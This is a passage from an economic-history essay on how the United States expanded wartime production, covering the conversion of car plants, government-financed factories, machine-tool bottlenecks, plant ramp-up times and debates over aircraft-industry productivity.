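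Time reported that the agreement would release 70,000 skilled workers and 1.38 million tons of steel, nearly 2 percent of American capacity. Two days later, Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, announced that the company was not planning a 1943 model, which would free another 15 million hours of work and $35 million of machine tooling. Reuther had asked for about as much labor, 12 to 16 million hours from 12,000 to 15,000 mechanics working 40 hours a week for six months. But the industry still went ahead with the 1942 model, and Reuther called the tooling for it the greatest waste of skilled labor in the whole program.

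A second agency, the Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, thought 20 percent was far too little and announced a compulsory cut of 50 percent without consulting Knudsen's staff. After a long dispute, Knudsen ordered a 43 percent reduction for the year from August 1941, although one official history puts the figure at 50 percent. His staff had been reluctant to cut production further because they feared carmakers would lay off workers before there were enough military contracts to employ them. They also lacked a full estimate of military needs, so they could not easily tell which plants to convert first.

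In October 1941, 62 percent of the car companies' defense work was scheduled for new government-funded plants and 38 percent for converted car plants. The split partly reflected what the companies were making. Trucks and jeeps suited existing lines, while tanks and bombers often needed larger buildings. But officials had also made these plans when carmakers wanted to keep their factories for cars, so the 38 percent doesn't measure how much defense work those factories could have handled.

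Pearl Harbor gave the government the authority it had lacked. At its first meeting, in January 1942, the War Production Board decided that carmakers would stop building passenger cars once they had filled that month's quotas. The industry's defense work grew by 46 percent in the next two months. By July, an estimated 95.1 percent of the industry was working on defense. Companies that could no longer make cars had little else to do, so that share would have been high even if many of their old machines were standing idle.

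### How far events proved Reuther right

People who argue that Reuther was right most often cite figures on machine tools. Before the war, carmakers said they could convert only 10 to 15 percent of theirs, but 66 percent were on war work by June 1942. Other estimates also make the companies look too pessimistic. Early estimates of how much of their plant could be adapted ranged from 15 to 50 percent, and the industry's own was the lowest. The Office for Emergency Management later judged that three-quarters of the plant was either in use for military vehicles or suitable for retooling.

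Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, testified that the carmakers had given the government inaccurate figures early on. A Senate committee under Harry Truman noted that the carmakers changed their position only when the government's restrictions made car production impossible. Wanek finds no direct evidence that they deliberately misled anyone. In 1940, they might reasonably have counted a machine as unconvertible if it could not make aircraft parts while also making cars, or could not do so without expensive new tooling. By 1942, the government was paying for much of the tooling and car production had stopped.

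That difference also weakens the case for Reuther. He had promised 500 planes a day with no cut in car output, which is why Wilson called the plan "guns and butter". The 66 percent came after the industry had stopped making passenger cars. It shows Reuther was right about how adaptable the machines were, but it can't show that using only their idle hours would have been enough. To use those hours, carmakers would have had to spread production evenly through the year, store cars until buyers wanted them, and guess demand for each model months in advance. They would also have kept using steel and other metals that weapons makers needed.

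His production target was also unrealistic. At 500 planes a day, a year of 300 working days would yield 150,000 fighters. The United States made 296,429 aircraft of all types between July 1940 and July 1945, or about 160 a day, even though it built huge new factories and stopped making cars. That record gives no reason to think the spare capacity of one industry could have produced three times as many after six months.

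Reuther's strongest argument was about toolmakers. Tools had to be designed and made before any large conversion, whatever the aircraft, and the industry could have started this work in early 1941 without closing any car lines, giving up only the next year's styling. He also saw that if companies worked separately, some tool shops would be idle while others had more orders than they could handle. After Pearl Harbor the carmakers set up a council to share patents and production methods, and by July 1943 more than 22,000 companies were taking part in the industry's defense contracts. A similar arrangement in 1941 would probably have brought some war production forward by several months, but it would not have supplied the missing aluminum or the buildings for heavy bombers.

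## Building new plants and how the times compared

Converted factories alone could not have made all the munitions the military wanted, so the United States also built new ones. Building them took scarce materials, machinery and labor away from current production, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies (1996). It reports that spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942. According to Gropman, Germany instead used its materials to get more weapons from its existing factories.

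The aircraft industry grew especially fast. Its floor space rose from 13 million square feet in January 1940 to 175 million in December 1943, as figures in The Army Air Forces in World War II show (in millions of square feet; the totals from 1943 on include glider plants):

| Date | Airframes | Engines | Propellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1939 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 9.5 |
| January 1940 | 9.6 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
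| January 1941 | 17.9 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 25.5 |
| January 1943 | 77.5 | 31.8 | 5.2 | 117.1 |
| December 1943 | 110.4 | 54.2 | 6.8 | 175.0 |
| December 1944 | 103.0 | 54.9 | 7.9 | 167.4 |

Engine plants grew by a factor of 18 between January 1940 and December 1943. Dodge's new engine plant in Chicago eventually had 6.4 million square feet, about as much as the entire engine industry had at the start of 1941.

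### Why private money held back

Foreign governments paid for much of the early growth. By June 1940 Britain and France had committed $72 million to expanding American aircraft plants and speeding up their production, and by February 1941 the total was $123 million. Their orders had roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines. The official history estimates that this brought the peak of American aircraft production forward by as much as a year.

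American companies were much more reluctant to invest their own money, because a weapons plant might be worthless once the orders stopped. Tax law made the risk worse. Manufacturers said they would need 16 to 20 years to deduct the cost of a new plant from their taxable profits, far longer than the emergency was likely to last. In June 1940 Congress also lowered the limit on profits from military aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 percent of cost, and the manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress provided $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33 of them.

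In October Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies deduct the cost of a defense plant over five years. If a company built a plant for $10 million and the war ended after three years, it would have deducted $1.5 million by then at 5 percent a year, or $6 million at 20 percent. The faster deduction reduces the company's loss but doesn't remove it, because a deduction saves only the tax on the amount deducted.

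Companies used the five-year rule for about $6.5 billion of facilities, roughly a quarter of manufacturing investment in the period, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*. Most of these projects were small. The War Department's certificates covered less than $300,000 each on average.

Large plants were harder to finance. In June 1940 Knudsen wanted Curtiss-Wright to run a new plant near Cincinnati that would make more than 12,000 aircraft engines a year. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a government lender set up during the Depression, offered to lend the company the full cost at 3 percent interest. Curtiss-Wright would repay the loan only from an $800 surcharge on each engine, and it would own the plant afterward. The company would also get $22 million in interest-free working capital.

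Curtiss-Wright turned the offer down. American Affairs gives two reasons. Military orders might have stopped before the plant was paid off, and the extra $800 per engine would have counted toward the company's profit limit. The loan put none of Curtiss-Wright's own credit at risk, so the profit limit seems the more convincing explanation. In steel, fear of surplus capacity was more clearly the obstacle. Eugene Grace, the head of Bethlehem Steel, accepted that the war effort needed more mills but said they would have "no commercial value" and that he could not justify spending stockholders' money on them.

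### The Defense Plant Corporation

Clifford Durr, the RFC's general counsel, thought the Curtiss-Wright offer was far too generous. He argued that if the government paid for a plant, it should own it. Durr and his deputy, Hans Klagsbrunn, drafted the law that allowed this, and in August 1940 the RFC created a subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, to carry it out.

A typical project began when the War Department or another agency asked for a plant and named a company to run it. The corporation paid for the land, building and machines, kept the title, and leased everything to the company. The company supplied the managers, hired the workers and sold the output to the military. It often had an option to buy the plant after the war. In about 70 percent of cases, the sponsoring agency immediately repaid the corporation a fixed share of the cost and promised to repay the rest if Congress provided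 the money.

The lease divided the risks between the government and the company. The government would be stuck with the plant if the war ended early, and the company would earn less if it ran the plant badly. The lease also solved a problem that Klagsbrunn had noticed. Manufacturers could not get loans without orders, orders without a plant, or a plant without loans.

The government had other ways to pay for plants. It could build one directly and hire a contractor to run it, as the Army did with its tank plant in Detroit. It could also let a company build with a bank loan and reimburse the company over five years. The second method involved so much paperwork that Curtiss-Wright, after trying it, went back to the RFC in 1941.

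By the end of 1945, the Defense Plant Corporation had authorized nearly $9 billion for plants and equipment, according to *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* by the RFC's chairman, Charles Henderson (1946). The government provided 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945, mostly through the Defense Plant Corporation. Private companies ran most of these plants, but the government carried almost all the financial risk.

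According to Henderson's figures, the RFC and its subsidiaries authorized $2.1 billion in the 18 months to the end of 1941, and twice as much, $4.2 billion, in the first six months of 1942, after Pearl Harbor. Only the plants funded in the earlier period could be ready for the first year of the war.

The corporation's staff tried to approve each request within 24 hours, and companies sometimes received their money the day after signing. This account comes largely from the corporation's own final report and from admirers, and American Affairs argues for a modern institution modeled partly on the corporation. Still, the contrast with the deadlock in the summer of 1940 is hard to dismiss.

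Government ownership did not guarantee speed. In June 1941 the staff had a deal ready with Reynolds Metals to expand aluminum smelting. Jesse Jones, who ran the RFC, took over the negotiations and made a different deal that gave nearly everything to Alcoa, until then the only American producer. The resulting dispute took months, and less than 10 percent of the planned new capacity was available when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Auditors later complained of "excessive disregard of cost" and records so poor that nobody could say exactly how much the government had invested in each plant. Some plants failed. The Army Air Forces spent more than $23 million on a factory in New Orleans for Higgins Aircraft, which had completed two cargo planes by the end of the war.

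### How long the plants took

The Army Air Forces calculated the average time from the start of a project to full operation:

| Project | Average time to full operation |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 months, including 18 to the first acceptable aircraft |
| Changing a working plant from one aircraft to another | 28 months |
| New aircraft-engine plant | 23 months |
| Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | About 23 months |
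| Expanding a working plant | About 21 months, to reach the new production schedule |

The construction lag for an assembly plant was 18 months, the minimum that Reuther had predicted. The plant then needed another 13 months after its first aircraft to reach its full production rate. Fighter plants started up faster than bomber plants, and the slowest projects took three and a half years.

The averages for new plants count from the start of construction, so they leave out the time officials spent on planning and contracts. President Roosevelt approved the first two of a group of inland bomber plants on November 16, 1940. By the time the companies signed construction contracts, in February and March 1941, the plan had grown to four plants, at Tulsa, Omaha, Fort Worth and Kansas City. All four were still working at 20 percent of capacity or less in December 1942, and they were not due to reach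 full operation until late 1943, about three years after Roosevelt's approval.

None of the combat-aircraft plants authorized after June 1940 had delivered a plane by Pearl Harbor. Most of the aircraft built in the first year of the war came from older plants, many of which had already added space. On average, an extension took ten months less than a new assembly plant, probably because the managers and many of the workers already knew the product. Some of the difference may also be due to extensions being smaller projects.

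The major manufacturers all preferred to extend their existing plants. The War Department wanted some new plants at least 200 miles from the country's borders, where they would be harder to attack, even though most of the industry and its skilled workers were near the coasts or the Great Lakes. This precaution against an attack, which never came, was part of the reason greenfield plants took longer.

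Changing models took nearly as long as building a new assembly plant, even though companies already had the building, the workforce and experience with aircraft. This suggests that much of the time went into engineering, tooling and learning to make the new plane. Companies lost less than 28 months of output because they usually kept the old line running during the change.

### Why converting an engine plant was no faster

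Aircraft engines are the only kind of product in the table made in both a new plant and a converted one. The times were about equal because the special machinery took roughly as long to make as a new building took to put up. A company could order the machines and put up the building at the same time, so already having a building didn't make the first engine ready any sooner.

In simplified form,

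time to full operation = max(B, M) + R,

where B is the time needed to prepare a building, M is the time needed to design, order and receive the machines, and R is the time needed to install them and bring production up to its full rate. Conversion shortens B, but it shortens M only if the old machines are suitable.

An existing building saves time only when the machines arrive before a new building would be ready. Suppose the machines take 12 months to arrive and another 11 months to reach full production. A company that needs 10 months to put up a new building and one that needs 2 months to clear an old one will both reach full production after 23 months. If the machines arrived in 4 months instead, the conversion would take 15 months and the new plant 21.

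About 61 percent of the Army Air Forces' plant spending went for machinery and equipment, 35 percent for constructing and altering buildings, and 4 percent for land and other items. Henderson's figures for the RFC, which paid for many other kinds of plants, were similar, at 63 percent for machinery and 34 percent for construction. Reusing a building could therefore save at most about a third of the cost of a typical new plant, unless some of the old machines were useful too. It could also save steel and builders' time, which other projects needed.

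The official history says that conversion was usually faster than new construction, so the tie applies only to engines. Conversion was probably easier for parts. In October 1940 the Air Corps expected that converting car plants to make aircraft parts would take much less than the 20 months a new assembly plant might need, and saw no reason for great haste. The Air Corps may have been overconfident. By May 1942 the president of North American Aviation was calling the car industry a "bottleneck" in the supply of parts, although he was not a neutral judge of a potential competitor.

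Many of the carmakers' engine plants were new or previously empty rather than converted. Packard used an empty plant in Detroit to make Rolls-Royce engines, while Ford spent more than $20 million of government money on a new plant beside its River Rouge works. Studebaker and Buick also built new plants, since no carmaker would convert alone. General Oliver Echols of the Air Corps complained that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler were insisting on new facilities and tools while buildings and machines at smaller carmakers such as Willys-Overland and Graham-Paige stood idle.

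### The supply of machine tools

Every way of increasing production eventually depended on the machine-tool industry. Time reported that before the build-up, the industry consisted of about 800 small, family-owned businesses that together sold $100 million to $150 million of tools in a normal year. They did little mass production. Many tools took six months or more to make, and the most specialized could take up to two years, according to Time's *Bottlenecks*.

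Mason Britton, a former publisher of the trade magazine American Machinist, joined the defense effort to set priorities for machine tools. He found that government planners knew the country needed new plants but generally did not yet realize that the buildings would be worthless without tools.

Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy* reported that the industry more than doubled its sales in 1940 while adding only 30 percent to its floor space. Orders grew even faster, and by the end of the year the backlog equaled about a year of work at full capacity. Some companies had orders for 18 months ahead. A factory without priority could therefore wait a year or more for a machine that took six months to build.

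Toolmakers had good reasons to expand cautiously. Demand in their trade swings widely, and many remembered how abruptly the War Department had canceled their contracts after the First World War. A large order could also help equip factories for many years, leaving toolmakers little work afterward.

The Defense Plant Corporation dealt with this fear by placing what it called pool orders. It promised to buy a batch of standard tools before any factory had asked for them, and it advanced 30 percent of the price in cash so the toolmaker could start work immediately. When a weapons manufacturer bought one of the machines, the corporation no longer had to buy it.

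The program began with up to $35 million in December 1940 and grew by $200 million a few months later, when the government was planning its bomber plants. By the end of the war, the pool had accounted for nearly half of all machine tools made in the United States since 1941. Henderson puts the total commitments at about $1.9 billion, but the RFC had to keep less than $3 million worth of tools. The guarantee cost almost nothing because the war went on and buyers appeared for almost everything, but it could have been very expensive if peace had come in 1941.

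Tool deliveries rose from $200 million in 1939 to $840 million in 1941, while the workforce grew from 43,000 to 110,000, according to Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*. The industry's trade association gave a lower figure for 1941, $775 million, but by either count the value of deliveries roughly quadrupled. Based on the higher figure, deliveries per worker rose by about 64 percent. Round-the-clock operation probably explains some of that increase, and higher prices may explain some too.

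After Pearl Harbor, the War Production Board asked for $166 million of machine tools a month, two-thirds more than the industry was then delivering. The trade association expected to deliver $1.5 billion over 1942, about three-quarters of what the Board had asked for. Production peaked in 1942, and American Machinist reports that the country made more machine tools between 1940 and 1943 than in the previous four decades.

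The shortage of machine tools then turned into a surplus, with the first spare tools noticed by officials in 1942 and many by mid-1943. Tools had been a serious constraint for about three years, even though the industry increased its output several times over. This delayed the supply of weapons to the troops, since a factory could not start until its tools arrived and its weapons then had to be delivered. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* pointed out that most of the weapons in use in 1942 were already six months old and came from plants that had opened in 1941.

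### Willow Run and Eastern Aircraft

Ford's Willow Run plant, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, was the most ambitious attempt to build bombers using the car industry's methods. Under the original plan, from the winter of 1940-41, Ford would make 100 sets of B-24 parts a month for other companies to assemble at Fort Worth and Tulsa. During 1941 the government roughly tripled the planned size of the plant so that it could produce 150 sets of parts and 200 complete bombers a month.

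Ford delivered its first complete bomber in September 1942, about 20 months after the original plan. That was close to the average for an assembly plant, but the plant was slow to reach full production. By the end of 1943 Ford had delivered 1,315 complete bombers, an average of 82 a month. In September 1943 the Materiel Command, the Army Air Forces' procurement arm, was so frustrated that it suggested the government take over the plant's management.

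Production then rose quickly. Ford delivered 5,476 bombers in 1944 and 1945, and completed 428 in August 1944, its best month. It also made 1,893 sets of parts for other plants. In 1944 Willow Run produced a greater weight of airframes than any other American plant, and its output in its best month was half that of the entire German airframe industry in its best month.

Some aircraft manufacturers doubted that this was the quickest or cheapest way to get the bombers. Ford's method needed extensive tooling and engineering before it produced many planes, and frequent design changes made both harder. A plant using older methods might have delivered more planes in 1943 but would probably have had trouble reaching 428 a month.

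General Motors converted existing plants instead. Its Eastern Aircraft Division assembled large numbers of Navy planes in former car and car-parts plants at Linden and Trenton, New Jersey. Apart from Ford, General Motors was the only company outside the established aircraft industry to assemble planes on a large scale. The official history doesn't date the two conversions, so we can't tell from it whether Eastern got into production faster than Ford.

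Even with exact dates, the comparison would be uneven because Eastern mainly built single-engine planes, while the B-24 had four engines and a 110-foot wingspan. The limited space in car plants was therefore a smaller obstacle for Eastern.

New plants also relied on converted ones for parts. At Omaha, Martin was to assemble bombers from parts made by Hudson, Chrysler and Goodyear. North American's Kansas City plant was to use parts from General Motors' Fisher Body division. A new assembly plant could therefore be ready on time and still stand partly idle because a converted factory was late delivering parts.

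### The Detroit tank plant

Some new plants started production much sooner than the aircraft averages suggest. Chrysler had idle capacity in 1940 but wanted to keep the space for future car production, and Knudsen preferred to make tanks in a single plant. The Army agreed to pay $21 million to build and equip a plant on farmland north of Detroit, and Chrysler agreed to run it.

Bos and Talbot (2001), in *Enough and On Time*, give the dates:

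| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15, 1940 | The Army and Chrysler sign the contract |
| September 11, 1940 | Ground preparation begins |
| Late January 1941 | Workers start moving in machinery before the last wall is up |
| April 11, 1941 | The first pilot tank drives a short distance inside the plant |
| Early December 1941 | The plant ships its 500th tank |
| April 1942 | It delivers its 2,000th tank |
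| December 1942 | It delivers 907 tanks, its monthly record |

The first tank came eight months after the contract, less than half the average time for a new aircraft assembly plant. Chrysler saved time by having its engineers plan the layout, more than 1,000 machine tools, and 8,500 jigs and fixtures while builders put up the walls. For several weeks, a steam locomotive heated the unfinished factory. The order was also placed before the tool shortage was at its worst, although Chrysler's president later recalled that the plant never had all the machine tools its schedules required.

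The eight months covers only the time to a pilot tank. The plant had 230 hourly workers when it finished that tank and almost 5,400 by late 1942. Its record month came 28 months after the contract. By then the Army had added a second assembly bay, and the plant had retooled for a new model, the M4 Sherman, without interrupting production.

Railway manufacturers provide the closest comparison with conversion. Baldwin Locomotive, Pullman Standard and Pressed Steel Car used their existing works to build the Grant, the British version of the M3 tank that Detroit was building. The Army accepted the first Grant in August 1941, according to *Cruiser Tank Grant I*, an enthusiast-maintained reference page on AFV Database. By then American Locomotive, Baldwin and the new Detroit plant were producing M3s in quantity.

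The new plant thus kept pace with the converted works. The comparison is rough because the railway companies may have started later, and passing an Army inspection is harder than driving a pilot tank across a shop floor. Before production began, the Army decided that the tank Chrysler had first planned to make was obsolete, so all the companies, whether they used new or existing plants, had to wait for engineers to finish designing the M3.

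Like the new bomber plants, the Detroit factory depended heavily on other companies. It eventually became mainly a final assembly plant for parts from more than 700 suppliers. Although the building was new, it still relied on many older factories for engines, transmissions and armor.

### Explosives, metals and synthetic rubber

Some products had almost no civilian counterpart. A car plant could not make explosives, which require chemical equipment and enough space between buildings to contain an accident. Hacker reports that where the country lacked plants for particular munitions, the government used existing manufacturers' expertise to build and staff new ones. Most of these plants were operating before the United States entered the war. The new combat-aircraft plants had not delivered a plane by then.

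Chemical processes and standard shells were probably easier to plan for than aircraft, whose designs kept changing. The Army's interwar plans also helped by identifying some of the necessary goods and likely shortages. Interwar planners and industrial leaders had expected mobilization as a whole to take 18 months, but it took several years.

Light metals also needed new plants. Plants financed by the Defense Plant Corporation accounted for 90 percent of American magnesium production and 58 percent of aluminum smelting and refining. Aluminum capacity grew nearly eightfold within four years, despite the months lost in negotiations, and production peaked at 1.84 billion pounds in 1943.

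The United States had to build almost an entire synthetic rubber industry after Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut off most of its natural rubber imports. Existing tire factories could shape rubber but not make it. The corporation financed 51 plants, which produced 96 percent of the country's synthetic rubber. Henderson puts their cost at about $700 million, or roughly $14 million each. Private companies ran the plants for the government's account rather than leasing them, and by 1945 the plants had produced over a million tons.

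## Raising output in plants already at full capacity

Aircraft production kept rising long after the national economy reached full capacity in late 1941. New floor space accounts for much of the increase, but manufacturers also learned to produce more with the space and workers they had. From January 1942 on, hours worked and floor space each grew by a factor of about 2.5, while aircraft output grew by a factor of 3.5. Ilzetzki concludes that total factor productivity rose by about 35 percent.

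These plants were already running hard. Ilzetzki measures utilization by comparing each plant's hours of work with the hours it would reach with its busiest shift on duty all 168 hours of the week. By this strict standard, the median airframe plant used 52 percent of its capacity at the peak in late 1942, or about 87 hours a week, compared with a usual level of around 35 percent, or 60 hours, before and after the war. Utilization then fell quickly in 1943, just as productivity surged, so longer running hours can't explain the gain.

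### What extra orders did to productivity

Every aircraft manufacturer sent the Army Air Forces monthly reports, which cover 61 plants and 83 models. They give the hours of work that went into the last plane delivered each month, including work on parts made elsewhere. Ilzetzki treats each combination of plant and model as one production line. He measures output in planes rather than dollars, so price changes don't distort the results.

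The main difficulty is that officials sent orders to the plants they expected to deliver, so a busy plant's high productivity might be the cause of its orders rather than the result. Ilzetzki therefore uses an instrument, a variable that affects a plant's orders but has nothing to do with how well that plant is run. He predicts demand for one plant's bombers from the national output of bombers on all the other production lines in the same month, and does the same for fighters, trainers, transports and two smaller groups.

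The method works only if military needs determined the mix of aircraft types. Britain needed fighters in 1940 and 1941, and American plans after Pearl Harbor relied heavily on bombing. Demand for fighters rose again in 1943 as it became clear that bombers needed escorts. In August of that year, 60 of 376 bombers were lost in a raid on Schweinfurt, Germany, which was beyond the fighters' range.

In simplified form, the equation is

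growth in productivity = β × predicted demand + past production + month effect + line effect,

with productivity and demand in logarithms. The month effect removes anything that affected all production lines at once, and the line effect removes lasting differences between them. The coefficient β is the percentage gain in productivity for each 1 percent of extra demand. In the version that Ilzetzki published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024, the gains after 12 months were:

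| Plants | Aircraft per hour worked | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| All plants | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| Lower utilization at the start of the war | 0.28% | 0.27% |
| Higher utilization at the start of the war | 0.52% | 0.50% |

A production line with 10 percent more orders would make about 5 percent more aircraft per hour of work a year later. If it still had the extra orders then, it could fill them with about 5 percent more hours instead of 10.

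The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for total factor productivity runs from about 0.28 to 0.73, and earlier drafts put the gain at 0.2 percent and then at a third of a percent. The result also depends entirely on the instrumental variable, because a simple comparison of orders and productivity shows almost no relationship. Ilzetzki suggests that officials may have steered some orders toward less productive plants in places with more available workers, which would hide the effect in that comparison.

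The larger gain in plants that started near capacity is less certain. These plants were older, averaging 137 months compared with 65 for other plants. The difference in gains remains when Ilzetzki controls for age, but the instrument predicts demand only weakly in that test. When he uses each plant's utilization a year earlier instead of at the start of the war, the extra gain is no longer statistically significant.

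### How the plants did it

Ilzetzki argues that a plant's costs climb steeply as it approaches its limit. Overtime pay in the aircraft industry was typically 50 percent above the normal rate, and machines wear out faster when they run longer. In his model, the cost of running a plant at utilization U is proportional to U/(1 − U), so the cost of a little more running time is proportional to 1/(1 − U)². That cost is 83 percent higher at 52 percent utilization than at 35 percent. Adopting a better production method has a fixed cost, but it saves more at a plant that is already near its limit.

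In a simulation without any productivity gain, the average plant needs about six times its prewar capital and workforce to meet wartime demand, whereas the actual increase was about threefold. If orders are known two years earlier, a simulated plant can expand gradually, and there is less reason to change its methods.

One weakness of this explanation is that the government reimbursed most manufacturers' costs, so they had little financial reason to save money. Pressure to deliver planes on time may have mattered more than the cost of overtime.

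Ilzetzki examines three changes that could have raised output. The first is the move to line production. Before the war, workers built aircraft largely by hand, and a Ford executive who visited Consolidated's San Diego plant compared its planes to tailored suits. Manufacturers then arranged equipment in the order of the work, scheduled the flow of thousands of parts, and balanced the lines so that each supplied the right number of components. Much of this was reorganization rather than new machinery, but it had been too expensive at peacetime volumes.

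Ilzetzki's team searched newspapers, business magazines and company reports for the first mention of each new technique at each plant. In October 1941, for example, *Business Week* reported that a conveyor line at Martin's Baltimore plant had halved the hours of work on some subassemblies. Nearly half the plants had adopted at least one such technique by the end of the war. Plants that had built more aircraft adopted more techniques over the following year, but only if they had started the war with high utilization. This is only a correlation, and reporters may have paid more attention to the busiest plants.

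The second change is subcontracting. After Pearl Harbor, the share of hours worked in smaller feeder plants rose from 10 to 30 percent. Extra orders led plants with high initial utilization to subcontract much more work, while subcontracting by other plants hardly changed. This relieved crowded factories but did not necessarily raise productivity, because Ilzetzki's data include the hours worked in feeder plants. Many executives thought subcontracting was more trouble than it was worth, since they had to supervise the suppliers and inspect their parts repeatedly. It also depended on finding workers and space elsewhere, often in small towns outside the tightest labor markets, so it was partly a way to use the remaining spare capacity.

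The third is lower absenteeism. The median plant lost about 5 percent of its working hours to absence in early 1943, 9 percent that December and 5 percent again by 1945. Companies sent nurses to visit absent workers, paid for child care and offered war bonds as prizes for perfect attendance. Cutting absence from 9 to 5 percent gives a plant about 4 percent more hours from the same workforce. It doesn't directly raise output per hour worked, because that figure excludes missed hours.

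Line production is therefore the most convincing of the three explanations for higher productivity. It may also be the hardest to repeat, since a factory that already uses production lines can't make the same change again.

The boundary between productivity and utilization is not always clear. In *Discussion*, his comments on an early draft of the study, Chodorow-Reich (2021) gives the example of a company that rearranges an assembly line to take up less space and then adds another group of workers. The extra output could count as higher productivity or as fuller use of the building. The distinction matters for how long the gains can continue, because a company may keep finding better methods after its building is full.

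Faster work does not seem to have made the planes much worse. The centers that modified new planes and repaired their flaws did not add more staff when productivity rose at the plants supplying them. This evidence is indirect because, as far as Ilzetzki knows, no systematic records of quality survive.

### The learning curve

Engineers had noticed before the war that each additional plane of the same type took less work. The engineer T. P. Wright described the pattern in 1936 with what is now called a learning curve:

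hours for the Nth plane = hours for the first plane × N^(−b)

The exponent b sets how quickly the hours fall. The economist Kenneth Arrow, quoted by Chodorow-Reich, gave it as 1/3 for airframes, so each doubling of the number built multiplies the hours by 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79. If the 100th airframe takes 50,000 hours, the 200th takes about 39,700, and output per hour rises by 26 percent.

The gains come quickly at first and then slow, because each doubling of total output requires more planes than the last. A plant that makes 50 planes a month needs two months to go from its 100th to its 200th, four more to reach its 400th, and eight more to reach its 800th.

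According to *Revisiting the Flying Fortress Learning Curve*, Wright had data on only a small number of planes, fewer than 150 in one case and fewer than 40 in another. Later researchers found similar patterns in much larger production runs. Ilzetzki cites a 2022 study by Lafond and colleagues that combined data on wartime aircraft, ships and trucks and found an exponent of 0.32.

A learning curve shows that hours per unit fall as production accumulates, but not that practice is the reason. In Ilzetzki's data, the production lines with the most experience were already more productive the year before, so some of them probably received more orders because they were productive. After he controls for accumulated output, each 1 percent increase in demand still raises total factor productivity by 0.44 percent. But accumulated and current output move so closely together that he can't fully separate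 the effect of experience from that of larger scale.

Productivity gains from new equipment can also be mistaken for learning by doing. The standard example of learning by doing is the Liberty ship, a simple cargo ship that American yards built in large numbers during the war. According to Ilzetzki, Peter Thompson found in 2001 that new capital explained a large part of the yards' productivity growth. Suppose a yard installs better cranes between its 10th and 50th ships and needs 30 percent fewer hours for the 50th than for the 10th. Anyone who plots hours against the number of ships built will credit the whole reduction to experience, even if the cranes caused half of it.

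Whether gains come from experience or new equipment matters for a ramp because plants gain experience as they produce, while equipment such as cranes must first be built and installed. Thompson's estimates of the Liberty ship exponent, 0.21 and 0.26, imply that each doubling of experience raised output per hour by 16 to 20 percent. New machinery seems to explain less of Ilzetzki's result for aircraft. When he controls for each plant's spending on equipment, the gain in total factor productivity is 0.55 percent, slightly more than without that control.

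### Field's case that manufacturing became less productive

The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025) that wartime mobilization made American manufacturing as a whole less productive. He calculates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 1.40 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. He chose 1941 and 1948 because civilian goods dominated production in both years, which makes output easier to compare.

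His method subtracts the growth of capital and labor, weighted by their importance, from the growth of output. The output and labor figures below come from Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, and the capital figure from his later work:

1.98 − (0.3 × 6.75) − (0.7 × 1.94) = −1.40 percent a year

In 2018 Field counted only privately owned capital, which grew by 3.90 percent a year, and found a decline of just 0.55 percent. The rest of the decline comes from including the factories and machines the government had paid for. Much of this equipment was specialized for weapons and was no longer needed by 1948. The larger figure therefore partly reflects leftover war plants and is a poor guide to how well factories ran in 1943.

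In his 2023 article, *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field estimates that productivity fell 3.7 percent a year during the wartime ramp from 1941 to 1944, or about a tenth in total. He blames sudden changes in what factories made, disruptions to the supply of raw materials, and the behavior that shortages encouraged. A company that couldn't rely on its next delivery had good reason to hoard materials and parts, which could stop other companies' production lines.

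These estimates are less certain because munitions made up about 40 percent of manufacturing in 1944 and had no ordinary market price. Field uses the prices of consumer goods to convert spending into quantities. If munitions prices were 25 percent lower than this method implies, munitions output was a third higher and total manufacturing output about 13 percent higher, which would erase the decline up to 1944.

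Field accepts that the wartime figures are uncertain but doubts that the alternatives are better. Commerce Department economists assumed during the war that munitions prices were flat. More than half of the Federal Reserve's production index for 1944 was based on hours worked, adjusted by assumed gains in productivity, so using it to measure productivity would be circular. Evidence of shortages and stoppages makes some decline in productivity plausible, but its size is much less certain than the improvement on individual production lines.

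### How both findings can be true

Field agrees that workers and managers became better at making particular weapons. The productivity of a whole sector can still fall if many workers move from familiar products to new ones. Imagine 100 workers who all make cars until half of them switch to tanks:

| | Output per car worker | Output per tank worker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 10 | – | 10 |
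| First year after it | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Third year after it | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The tank workers double their productivity in two years, but the average is still 10 percent lower than before the switch. A plant that keeps its product avoids the initial loss of productivity that a converted plant has to make up through experience.

Ilzetzki's method leaves out most of the losses that Field emphasizes. The month effects remove the impact of shortages that affected every aircraft plant equally. Each design change also counts as a new model in the data, so a drop in productivity when a plant changes models doesn't affect the estimate. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of extra orders, but it can't show whether manufacturing as a whole became more productive.

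Productivity is also hard to compare when a plant changes products. Field's example is a switch from the B-24 bomber to the larger B-29, which cost about three times as much on average. Suppose the labor hours per B-24 fall from 40,000 to 20,000, and the hours per B-29 then start at 120,000 and fall to 60,000. Productivity improves within each run. If one B-29 is worth three B-24s, the plant ends the second run as productive as it ended the first, but if a B-29 is worth only two, the plant ends up a third less productive.

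The same problem affects the aircraft industry's overall record. Ilzetzki's estimate of a 35 percent rise in total factor productivity counts every plane equally, whether a small trainer or a heavy bomber. When output is measured by aircraft weight, the rise is about 250 percent.

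## How much of the American increase came from slack

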